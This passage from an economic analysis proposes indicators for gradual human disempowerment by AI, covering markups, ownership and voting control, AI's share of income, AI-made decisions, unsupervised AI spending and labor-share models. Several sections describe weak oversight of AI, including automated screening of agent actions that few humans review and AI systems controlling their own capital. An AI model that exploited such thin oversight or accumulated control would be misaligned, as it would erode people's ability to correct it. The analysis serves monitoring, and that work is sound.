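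The delay in estimating elasticities makes this worse. De Loecker and colleagues estimated each year's elasticity using data from two years before to two years after, so an estimate for 2026 would need data from 2028. An agency that can't wait has to use an older elasticity. If automation lowers the true elasticity by 0.02 a year and the agency's figure is two years old, the agency would use 0.28 when the true value is 0.24. With a wage share of 20%, it would report a markup of 1.4 when the true one is 1.2.

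The error is probably largest at the companies that matter most. Foster and colleagues found that standard estimates overstate how much output depends on materials at larger firms, which means they also overstate those firms' markups. Large firms also tend to adopt new technology first, so some of the faster markup growth that the OECD found at firms with AI patents could be due to this error.

A markup that rises because of automation is partly a valid warning of disempowerment, since it shows that firms need workers less. But it would lead people to blame a lack of competition, and the labor share provides the same information more simply.

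### Whether compute is a fixed or a variable cost

For AI companies, the hardest choice is which computing costs to count as variable. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 million and spends $40 million on computing to answer customers' requests and $30 million on computing to train its next model. With an output elasticity of 1, as in the example of the firm with overhead, the markup is 2.5 if only the cost of answering requests counts as variable and 1.43 if both costs do.

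Answering requests seems to be a variable cost, because each additional request uses more computing power. Training a model costs the same whether it gets a thousand customers or a million, so it is closer to a fixed cost. But developers often use the same chips for both, and an outsider who sees only the total cost can't tell how much went to each.

Markup estimates also depend on the form of the contract, because a price fixed years ago can differ from what the chips are worth now. Suppose a developer spends 40% of its revenue on chips at a contract price of $2 an hour, while the market price has risen to $3. With an elasticity of 0.72, its markup appears to be 0.72/0.40, or 1.8. But if it could rent out its chips at the market price, using one for an hour costs it $3 in forgone rent. At that price, chip costs equal 60% of revenue and the markup is 1.2.

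Companies that only use AI have a similar problem. An insurer's cost of goods sold might be 70% of its revenue, including 10% of revenue for a rented AI service. If it buys its own servers and cancels the service, its cost of goods sold falls to 60%. With an elasticity of 0.85, its measured markup rises from 1.21 to 1.42, although its customers pay the same prices and the work hasn't changed. If many companies made this switch at once, the national average markup could rise considerably.

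The best candidate for a variable input is therefore the computing power a company rents by the hour to serve customers, valued at the current market price. It resembles the energy bought at market prices that Fernald and colleagues recommend. An agency would probably have to ask companies for this figure, since their total cloud spending can also include long contracts and model training.

### What a monitor should publish

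No single markup series is reliable enough to trigger a warning. An agency could instead publish a small set of estimates and commit to the same methods in advance, so that nobody can choose the version with the most convenient trend. The set should include:

- labor-based and materials-based markups
- versions with and without overhead
- broad and narrow industry groups
- averages with and without finance and insurance

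The agency should show the materials-based and labor-based estimates side by side, because a rise in both would be much better evidence of growing power over prices than a rise in the labor-based estimate alone. The agency should also report what fraction of the differences in revenue shares the elasticities explain, as Fernald and colleagues propose. If the figure is only 4%, readers will know that the method attributes almost none of those differences to technology.

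Comparing the company data with the national accounts would catch some of the larger errors. In 1977, labor's share of value added was 31% in the manufacturing census but 58% in the official industry accounts. An economist who used the census figure could mistake pay and benefits missing from the census for market power.

The most useful check is to estimate markups in a few industries with the demand approach, which doesn't need output elasticities. Economists have rarely done this, and the results are mixed. Paul Grieco, Charles Murry and Ali Yurukoglu found that markups on cars in the United States fell substantially between 1980 and 2018, while production-based estimates suggest a rise. For beer, Jan De Loecker and Paul Scott found broadly similar markups with both methods, at least in some years. Hendrik Döpper and colleagues studied more than 100 categories of consumer products and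 found that markups rose between 2006 and 2019. De Loecker and colleagues also estimated a rise, but of a different size.

Researchers also disagree about what the combined evidence shows. Network Law Review's *Rising Market Power* surveys studies of single industries and attributes most of the changes over several decades to technology. Jonathan Baker and Fiona Scott Morton respond to this line of argument by arguing that many studies with different methods and weaknesses have found rising market power. Agreement between methods is good evidence if their errors are unrelated, but it is weaker evidence when several of the studies use the same database of listed companies, because they can then share errors.

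The AI model industry would be a good place for such a check, because platforms such as OpenRouter record prices and quantities. An agency could measure how much business a developer loses when it raises a price. However, a developer that keeps its prices low to attract customers would still appear to have little market power.

Open-weight models offer another way to estimate marginal cost. Several companies can host the same open model, so competition should push its price toward the cost of running it. Open models on OpenRouter are roughly 90% cheaper than closed models of similar ability, which implies a markup of about 10 if both cost about the same to run. Closed models may well cost more to run, so 10 is an upper limit. But the estimate doesn't require an output elasticity, and an agency could update it every week.

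## Measuring ownership and control of economic decisions

A markup shows how freely a seller can set its price, but not who owns the seller, who can replace its managers, or whether those managers still make the decisions. Data on who owns wealth are good, and data on who holds the votes are less complete. Almost no data exist on who makes the decisions, apart from a few measures that AI developers publish about themselves.

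### Who owns the wealth

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, summarized the distribution of American wealth in a July 2026 speech. The first column comes from Barr (2026), *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, except the middle group's share, which is 100% minus the other groups' shares. The second column divides each group's share of wealth by its share of households.

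| US households | Share of wealth | Wealth per household, compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | Under 3% | Under 0.06 times |
| Next 40% | About 38% | About 0.95 times |
| Top tenth | 59% | 5.9 times |
| Top thousandth (part of the top tenth) | 15% | 150 times |

The average household in the top 0.1% therefore owns at least 2,500 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. If AI moved $100 of income from wages to capital and households received it in proportion to their wealth, the bottom half would get less than $3. Barr adds that the gap tends to widen by itself, because people who already own assets can reinvest what they earn.

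These figures are a weaker measure of business ownership because they include houses and cars. The bottom half's share of corporate ownership is therefore probably even smaller than 3%.

The figures also move with the stock market. Suppose the top tenth has $59 of wealth, $30 of it in shares, and everyone else has $41, $5 of it in shares. If share prices halve, the top tenth's share of wealth drops from 59% to about 53%, even though everyone still owns the same shares. A warning system should track what fraction of all shares each group owns, as well as what the shares are worth.

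### Who votes the shares

A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in an AI developer receives part of its profits, but normally the fund or its asset manager casts the votes. Many technology companies also have shares with extra votes, usually for the founders. The table shows a hypothetical company with 100 shares. The founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each. Pension funds own 60 shares and other investors own 30, all with one vote each.

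| | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10% | 52.6% |
| Pension savers | 60% | 0% |
| Pension fund managers | 0% | 31.6% |
| Other investors | 30% | 15.8% |

If one shareholder has ten votes per share and everyone else has one, that shareholder can outvote all the others combined by owning just over one eleventh of the company. Meta has both kinds of shares, and in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned roughly 14% of its shares and had about 61% of the votes.

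OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring separated share ownership from control differently. Its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the whole board, while Microsoft received about 27% without that right.

Widely held shares could protect people's incomes even if wages collapsed, but they would do much less to preserve people's say in what companies do. The objection that people will be fine as long as they own the AI is therefore stronger for income than for control. A wealth survey would show pension savers doing well whether or not they had a say in company decisions.

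An agency could count the smallest number of people or organizations able to appoint a majority of the board at each of the 20 largest companies. At Meta, that number is one. Listed US companies have to disclose their largest shareholders every year, so most of this information is public. Unlisted developers can keep their shareholder agreements private, and those agreements sometimes affect who appoints the board more than the number of shares does.

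### AI's share of GDP

Ownership figures measure control only if owners, or the people they appoint, are in charge. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that don't depend on this. One is AI's share of GDP, which they want counted separately from labor and capital.

The simplest version would add up what customers pay AI developers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in August at over $40 billion a year, extrapolated from recent sales. Simon Willison's *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* figure of $65 billion for Anthropic in July, calculated the same way. The total is over $105 billion, about 0.3% of US GDP.

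This is only a rough starting point, because some of the customers are abroad and revenue isn't value added. If a developer spends $60 of every $100 on rented computing, it adds at most $40 of value, and someone has to decide whether the cloud company's $60 also counts as AI. Revenue also leaves out AI that companies build for their own use, such as the systems that choose advertisements for Google. Developers know their own sales, and a statistical agency could ask other businesses what they spend on AI, but no one has a record of what in-house AI contributes.

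A bigger difficulty is that AI could take over more work while its share of GDP falls. The OECD found that quality-adjusted AI prices fell by nearly 80% in a little over two years. If customers responded to such a fall by using four times as much AI, they would spend 20% less on it.

### The human share of labor income

Another proposed measure treats payments for AI's work as if they were wages:

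human share of labor income = human labor income / (human labor income + AI labor income)

This measure is useful because it compares people directly with the AI that might replace them. Unlike the labor share, it wouldn't fall just because the government raised tariffs or buildings wore out faster.

AI labor income doesn't appear in the national accounts because an AI system isn't an employee and nobody pays it. When a firm buys an AI service, the accounts record a purchase from another company. When a firm develops its own AI system, they record an investment in software, and any income the system generates becomes part of the firm's operating surplus.

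Suppose an insurer has value added of $100 and pays $60 of it in wages. It then replaces workers earning $20 with an AI service that costs $5. Its sales stay the same, but it now buys $5 more from other firms, so its value added drops to $95, of which $40 is wages. The AI developer buys nothing from other firms, so its value added is $5, of which $1 is wages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value added of both firms | $100 | $100 |
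| Human labor income | $60 | $41 |
| Everything else | $40 | $59 |
| Labor share | 60% | 41% |

To calculate the human share of labor income, an economist has to choose a value for AI's work. Using the service's $5 price, minus the $1 already counted as human pay, values the work at $4 and puts the human share at 91%. Using the wages the AI replaced values the work at $20 and puts the human share at 67%.

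Neither choice is satisfactory. Like AI's share of GDP, the price-based version barely counts AI work that is cheap. The replaced-wage version is more informative at first, but it becomes increasingly hypothetical because it values AI's work at the wages of people who no longer do that job. It is also unclear how to count work that no company would ever have paid a person to do, such as reading every email a customer has sent in ten years.

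A very rough calculation suggests that this is still at an early stage in the United States. Employees' pay and benefits come to about $16.2 trillion a year. If all $105 billion of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue were AI labor income, the human share would be 99.4%. If each of those dollars had replaced four dollars of wages, as at the insurer, it would be about 97.5%. An agency could publish both versions and watch the gap between them. A growing gap would mean that AI was replacing more human pay for each dollar spent on it.

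### The household share of demand

People influence the economy as customers too. Kulveit and colleagues note that US consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70% of GDP. The rest of final demand comes from business and housing investment, government, and trade. If production shifted toward serving machines and the companies that own them, the consumer share should fall.

Households' share of demand could fall a long way without anyone feeling poorer. Suppose GDP is $100 and households spend $70 of it. AI then raises GDP to $400 and household spending to $140. Households can buy twice as much, but their share of demand has fallen from 70% to 35%, so firms have far less reason to cater to them.

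This is the most practical of the new measures because the data already exist and come out every quarter. Its main weakness is that it also falls during ordinary investment booms. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could together spend about $330 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, or about 1% of US GDP. Even if all of that were extra domestic production, the household share would only drop from 70% to about 69.3%. A fall of that size could reverse when the data centers were finished, and the investment might eventually produce things that households want. An investment boom would be a much less likely explanation for a 10-point fall that lasted for years.

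The figure also doesn't show which households are spending or how much choice they have. US statisticians count medical care that Medicare buys for patients as household spending, although the government decides what to cover. If most people came to live on government payments, the household share of demand might stay high even though their income depended on political decisions. An agency should also publish the part of household spending that people pay for out of wages, or at least an estimate of it.

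### Decisions made by AI

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. This metric comes closest to capturing gradual disempowerment itself, and it is probably the hardest to measure.

The agency would first need a list of major decisions, perhaps including large investments, acquisitions, layoffs and the choice of main suppliers. It would also have to decide whether to count decisions or dollars. If an AI system makes 9,900 purchases averaging $1,000 and managers make 100 purchases averaging $1 million, AI makes 99% of the decisions but controls only 9% of the spending.

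When a manager approves an AI system's recommendation, the minutes will record the decision as the manager's. But managers who approve 980 of 1,000 recommendations may be approving whatever appears on the screen, or they may be reading carefully and finding that the advice is usually good. Approval rates can't distinguish these cases. The test mentioned earlier, slipping in recommendations that people ought to reject, would help to do so. Managers who caught 45 out of 50 would clearly still be exercising judgment, while those who caught only two would not.

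Only the companies have the necessary records, and they have little reason to share them. A board that mostly followed AI advice would probably not want shareholders or regulators to know. An agency would need either legal powers to inspect a sample of decisions or a confidential survey. A survey would depend on managers being honest with themselves about how much they still decide.

Some evidence comes from a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, more than half of which involved individual users delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). Delegating a consequential task doesn't necessarily mean handing over the decision. Someone who asks an AI to compare two mortgages may still choose the one it advised against.

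### Unsupervised AI spending

The third measure from Kulveit and colleagues is the scale of unsupervised AI spending, meaning money that an AI system spends without a person's approval. Money is easier to count than decisions. Banks and card networks see the payments, but they can tell that an AI agent made one only if the agent has its own account or card. Otherwise, the company that runs the agent would have to supply that information.

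The word "unsupervised" is ambiguous. Suppose a marketing director approves a budget of $1 million a month, and an AI agent decides which advertisements to buy with it. No person approves individual purchases, but a person set the limit and can cut it next month. It would be sensible to report this spending separately from spending where an AI system also sets the budget, because the latter is much closer to a loss of control.

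The measure also needs to exclude turnover. Automated trading systems already buy and sell shares without human approval, and a system that buys and resells the same $1,000 of shares 1,000 times in a day makes $1 million of purchases. If the agency counted these purchases, a busy day on the stock market would look like a sudden transfer of economic power. The agency would do better to count lasting commitments, such as equipment orders, leases and supply contracts.

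### The AI Power Disparity Index

Instead of a single figure, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a composite index of how power is distributed among groups such as technology companies, policymakers, researchers and civil society. They start from the idea that one actor has power over another if it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do, and they break this down into several dimensions. A cloud company's power over the AI developers that rent its chips shows how they would apply:

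- **Bases** are the resources behind the power, here the chips.
- **Means** are the ways of using them, such as deciding which developer gets chips first in a shortage.
- **Scope** is what the cloud company can affect, perhaps when a developer trains its next model.
- **Degree** is how much more likely the developer becomes to do what the cloud company wants.

The framework also considers how many actors are subject to the power, what its holder gives up to use it, and what the other side loses by refusing. Like a chokepoint measure, this last dimension separates suppliers that customers can quickly replace from those they can't.

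The index is still a design, with no measurements yet. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators through the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Choosing the weights would come later and raises separate problems.

Even a finished index would cover only the power of people and organizations that shape AI. By design, it excludes the power of AI systems themselves, so it could stay the same, like the market figures, while companies handed their important decisions to AI.

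### What Anthropic's users delegate

Some AI developers can see directly how people use their systems. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude as augmentation, in which a person works with Claude, or automation, in which Claude does the task itself. The following figures for Anthropic's consumer service come from notes on the reports, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026).

| Share of conversations, 2025 | January | March | August | November |
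|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 41% | 42% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 55% | 55% | 47% | 52% |

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported 57% and 43% for the first edition. These figures probably differ because they exclude conversations that fit neither category, since 55 is 57% of 96.

These four samples show no clear trend. Automation rose by 7 points between March and August, then fell by more than half that amount. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told Axios that the line between fully delegating a task and going back and forth with the model was subtle and still emerging. Some of the movement may therefore come from how the conversations were classified.

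The consumer service also matters less for this purpose than business use. Businesses mostly connect to Claude through their own software, where Anthropic found that most use was automated. The two series need to stay separate because a shift in their shares of total use can change the combined automation rate. Suppose 45% of consumer use and 80% of business use is automated. If business use grows from a fifth of the total to half, overall automation rises from 52% to 62.5%, although neither group has changed its habits.

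In January 2026 Anthropic added measures of task complexity, skill, purpose, success and AI autonomy. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2026) explains that Claude generates them by answering set questions about anonymized transcripts. The autonomy measure seems the most relevant to a warning system, because it can distinguish a long task that Claude completes alone from a one-line translation, even though both can count as automation. But these figures describe only Anthropic's customers. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of consumer conversations and half of business traffic, far more than their share of the economy.

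### How much of its own research AI leads

The most detailed figures on AI taking over decisions come from inside an AI developer. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The estimate uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

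| Level of AI involvement, August 2026 | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0% |
| AI leads | 26% |
| AI collaborates | More than 64% |
| Less than collaboration | Under 10% |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured this. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did. A separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement.

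The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but there are reasons for caution about the exact number. The investigator and the judge are both versions of Claude, so they could make the same mistakes. Anthropic also has reasons to welcome a high figure, since it sells Claude and its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down. Finally, the scale has discrete levels, so if most tasks were already close to the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement in Claude could have pushed many of them over it within a few months. Publishing the whole distribution, including earlier months, would show whether this happened.

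A share of tasks is also different from a share of influence, since Claude could lead all of the debugging without making any of the choices about what to research. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, identifies the choice of research direction as one of the consequential decisions that could pass to AI as it moves from collaborating to leading. An earlier Anthropic experiment compared Claude with human researchers on a smaller choice of this kind, which was what to do next at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The experiment tested Claude's ability and did not measure how often researchers let it choose, but they have less reason to make these choices themselves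 as Claude gets better at them.

How much of Anthropic's AI work counts as supervised depends on whether supervision includes automated screening. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August. An automated system screened every action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of those reach a person, according to IT之家. All of this work is supervised if automated screening counts, but people review only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and a far smaller fraction of the total.

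In the only close look outsiders have had, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. This supports the view that AI does a significant part of the work, but METR measured speed, and research can speed up while people still make all the important choices.

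In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations regular access to its internal data, which would help if they can publish enough for others to check.

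The method could work outside AI companies. An agency could sample tasks from the records of banks, insurers and hospitals and rate them on the same scale. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary on a Korean programming forum, says outside verification would require a common method and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model. For a warning system, it would also help to have people rate a random part of the sample, and to record separately who chose the goal of each task and who could have stopped it.

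## Whether the indicators would move before people lose influence

There are still few measures of who makes economic decisions, so a warning system has to rely mainly on the labor share and other income figures. These are useful only if they move while people can still do something about the cause. Economic models suggest that the labor share could give many years of warning or almost none, depending on how much production depends on tasks that machines can't yet do. Evidence on whether a falling labor share leads to a loss of political influence comes largely from oil-rich states, and political scientists disagree about what it shows.

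### Why the labor share can hold up and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy that produces output by combining many small tasks. People can do all of the tasks, while machines start with the simpler ones and can do more every year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when machines can do all of them.

The tasks are complements, so doing more of one helps little without more of the others. Suppose a bakery's machines can bake 1,000 loaves a day but its drivers can deliver only 300. The bakery gains nothing from another oven but a lot from another driver, so drivers earn good wages even though machines do most of the work. If machines can also drive, a driver is worth only as much as the machine that could do the same job.

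Before that point, automation affects wages in two opposite ways. People crowd into the tasks that remain, which makes each extra worker less valuable, and investors build more machines, which makes each worker more valuable. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the balance comes down to one equation, which holds as long as labor is scarcer than capital:

labor income / capital income = capital per worker × (share of tasks only people can do / share machines can do)²

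At the start, machines can do 60.8% of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. The ratio of labor income to capital income is 4.6 × (0.392/0.608)², or 1.91, which gives a labor share of 66%.

The table applies the model to three cases. In the first, nobody builds new machines. In the second, investors immediately build every machine that is worth building. The third uses a separate example from Korinek and Suh, in which the tasks are much stronger complements and capital stays at 10 units per worker.

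| Tasks machines can do | Labor share, no new machines | Labor share, instant investment | Labor share, strong complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 66% | 68% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 46% | 63% | 99% |
| 80% | 22% | 58% | 91% |
| 90% | 18% | 52% | 14% |
| 99% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| 100% | 18% | Falls toward 0% | 9% |

In the first case, the labor share is a good early warning because it starts falling at once. In the second, it is still close to half when people are needed for only 1% of tasks, and it collapses when machines take over the last of them. The third case is the most worrying for anyone monitoring the labor share, because it hardly moves until machines can do 80% of tasks, and almost all of the fall comes between 80% and 90%. The labor share levels in this case aren't realistic, but a real economy could follow the same pattern if its tasks were hard to substitute for one another.

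Real investment is gradual, so Korinek and Suh also simulate how the economy develops over time. If machines take 20 years to learn every task, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before the 20 years are up, because investors can't build machines fast enough to keep labor scarce. If machines take five years, wages collapse after about three, when roughly 16% of tasks still need people. In a "business-as-usual" scenario, where machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, wages keep growing and the labor share declines only a little.

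How fast the labor share falls could help a monitor tell these scenarios apart. Five years into the 20-year scenario, machines can do about 71% of tasks. Even if capital per worker had grown by half, the labor share would have dropped from 66% to about 54%, or more than 2 points a year, while wages might still look healthy. Under business as usual, it would drop by roughly 0.2 points a year. The official US labor share fell by about 0.7 points a year between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. That is faster than business as usual but much slower than the 20-year scenario, and tariffs and inflation probably account for part of it.

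Two complications make the model less reassuring. First, the economy may run short of a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity after 25, even under business as usual. Second, Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that high wages give firms a reason to automate the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh assume that automation advances at the same pace whatever workers earn. In their instant-investment case, wages rise more than 700-fold by the time machines can do 99% of tasks, and firms facing such wages would very likely try to automate the last 1%.

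A collapse might also be temporary. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year scenario, then begin to recover around year nine, once there are enough machines to make labor scarce again. A monitor in year four could not tell from the labor share alone whether a recovery was coming.

### When AI can do all essential work

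Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens after AGI arrives, as computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves indefinitely, because the computing power needed to replace them is worth more elsewhere.

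At that point, a worker can't earn more than the cost of the computing power that would do the same job. This puts a ceiling on the labor share:

labor share ≤ human compute / (human compute + AI compute)

Human compute is the computing power it would take to reproduce everyone's work. If AI compute equals human compute, the labor share can be at most 50%. After AI compute doubles three times, the ceiling is 11%, and when it reaches 100 times human compute, the ceiling is 1%.

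Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. Eight billion brains would then have between 4,000 and 400,000 times the computing power of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalent chips now in the world, a gap of 12 to 19 doublings. This suggests that the last part of the fall in the labor share would be quick. It doesn't show when the labor share would fall, since the ceiling applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work, and the share could fall earlier for other reasons.

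Other indicators might look fine throughout. Many people could still be doing familiar jobs, and Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they would earn more there, the economy wasn't using their labor efficiently.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy where people produce everything without any computing power. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete for other scarce resources, and workers today depend on plenty of scarce equipment. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation pushes wages down to what people would earn with no machines at all, which is 64% below the starting wage. The two models are consistent, but only Korinek and Suh's starts from an economy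 that resembles the present one.

How much notice workers get depends on what is holding automation back. If AI could already do the work but chips are scarce, Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually, occupation by occupation. If chips are plentiful and firms are waiting for better AI, each advance can cause a sudden drop in pay for the workers whose tasks it can do. A national labor share might give reasonable notice in the first case. In the second, a monitor would need pay data for individual occupations, and even those might only show the drop after it had happened. The rental price of chips could help a monitor judge which case applies, since a high price suggests that chips are scarce.

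Labor might keep a large share of income if people want some things because a human made them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference for human work could in theory push the labor share toward 100%. Once machines have given everyone plenty of excellent furniture and food, doubling the supply again is worth less to people than a concert ticket, and the number of musicians is limited. The essay still concludes that the labor share will probably fall toward zero. Land and other natural resources would also stay scarce, and governments or companies trying to outdo each other could spend without limit on weapons or lawyers. Enjoying human work also takes time, and people may prefer to use that time on something better that machines provide. This conclusion seems likely to be right, though by the essay's own account its arguments vary in rigor.

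*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates AI software from the physical capital it runs on, such as chips and robots. Each needs the other. If a warehouse has 100 robots and software that can direct only 10, the software is scarce and its owner can charge a lot for it. If the software improves until it can direct 1,000, the robots become scarce and most of the income goes to their owner. The paper applies this to three scenarios.

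| Scenario | Human labor's share | AI software's share | Physical capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Recovers after a dip | Rises, then falls toward zero | Settles at a stable level |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | Recovers after a longer dip | Rises for longer, then falls toward zero | Settles at a stable level |
| AI does all essential tasks | Falls toward zero | May soar, then falls toward zero | Rises toward 100% |

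AI software's share of income eventually falls in every row, so a fall is not reassuring by itself. The danger depends on whether the income goes back to workers or on to the owners of chips and robots. A monitor who watched only AI developers' profits could see them shrink and conclude that the danger had passed, just as income was shifting to the owners of data centers. Growiec and colleagues give no dates, and they leave market power out of the model, so a software monopoly could keep its income for longer than they suggest.

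### Whether states neglect citizens they don't need

A falling labor share matters politically if governments look after people partly because they need them, an argument that Kulveit and colleagues trace to the sociologist Charles Tilly. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education while they were still autocratic, and both became democracies after about two generations. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

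Oil offers a partial test, because it gives a government money that doesn't depend on most people's work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarizes Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument that rulers who live off natural wealth have less reason to provide education, infrastructure or freedom, and that automation could put the rulers of rich countries in the same position. Drago and Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of oil and minerals.

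In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Many of the supporting studies compare countries and find that autocracies with more oil are less likely to become democracies.

Oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of oil. A weak government might fail to develop either industry or democracy, leaving the country both autocratic and dependent on oil even if the oil did no political harm. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) tries to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, using data on resource wealth from 1800 to 2006. If oil props up autocrats, a country should become less democratic as its oil income grows, or at least be less democratic than it would otherwise have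 been. The paper finds no such tendency.

Andersen and Ross replied that two centuries is too long to treat as one period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies ran much of the world's oil production and kept much of the profit. After governments nationalized the industry, far more of the money reached the rulers, and Andersen and Ross find that oil did hinder democracy from then on. This answer is reasonable because the theory is about government revenue, not oil in the ground. Haber and Menaldo also use simple graphs of one country over time, but if a monarchy finds oil and remains a monarchy, the graph is flat whether or not the oil prevented a revolution.

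The evidence moderately supports the claim that oil money helps existing autocracies survive. It is much less informative about whether new wealth would undo an established democracy, which is the more relevant question for the United States. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them.

AI could eventually replace many of the people whom oil states still need to staff their armies, police forces and ministries, so it might reduce people's influence more than oil does. But private companies own most AI, and a government has to tax them to get the money, so influence might pass to the companies before it passes to the state. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the concentration of capital in AI has already given the technology sector a stronger interest in capturing its regulators.

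Under relative disempowerment, people could be comfortable and still have almost no say, so poverty would be a poor sign that they were losing influence. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman, for example, have spent oil money on public jobs and services while allowing little political opposition. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

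A more direct indicator is the fraction of government revenue that comes from taxing wages. Suppose wages are $60 of a $100 economy, and the government taxes wages at 30% and other income at 20%. It collects $18 from wages and $8 from other income, so 69% of its revenue comes from wages. If AI raises output to $400 and wages to $100, the government collects $30 from wages and $60 from other income. Workers pay more tax than before, but their share of the revenue has fallen to a third.

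### Influence lost while the labor share holds steady

People can lose influence without any change in the labor share if they keep their salaries but stop making the decisions. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers, and the law requires an officer to sign each loan. The bank introduces an AI system that assesses applications, and within two years the officers approve nearly everything it recommends. The bank's wage bill and value added haven't changed, so its labor share hasn't either.

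*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a reason to expect people to lose influence early on. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams are more productive but their output no longer reflects what their human members value, they could still outcompete others, and important work would drift away from human values while people were still employed.

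Policies that protect jobs could make this kind of miss more likely. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, can keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But a judge who signs rulings drafted by AI earns the same as one who writes them, so the labor share in a country with this policy would be a less informative measure of how much control people have.

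The labor share can also miss losses for most workers because it combines everyone's earnings. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills, and find that a shrinking group of superstars could earn ever more while automation devalued most other people's work. The top 1% of Americans now receive about a tenth of labor income. If they received half, and the labor share stayed at 60%, everyone else's wages would fall from 54% of value added to 30%. Those people would lose as much as if the labor share fell from 60% to about 33% and the top 1% still received a tenth of it. An agency can correct for this fairly easily by also publishing the labor share without the highest earners.

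Measures of inequality can fail in a similar way. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which AI systems control their own capital and trade largely with each other, alongside a slow-growing human economy. Inequality among people might decline, since AI systems would own most of the new wealth and surveys of households would not count it. They note that gains going to autonomous AI have the same mathematical effect on domestic inequality as gains going to foreigners. To detect the shift, an agency would need to compare household income with total output as well as comparing households with each other.

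### A falling labor share with influence intact

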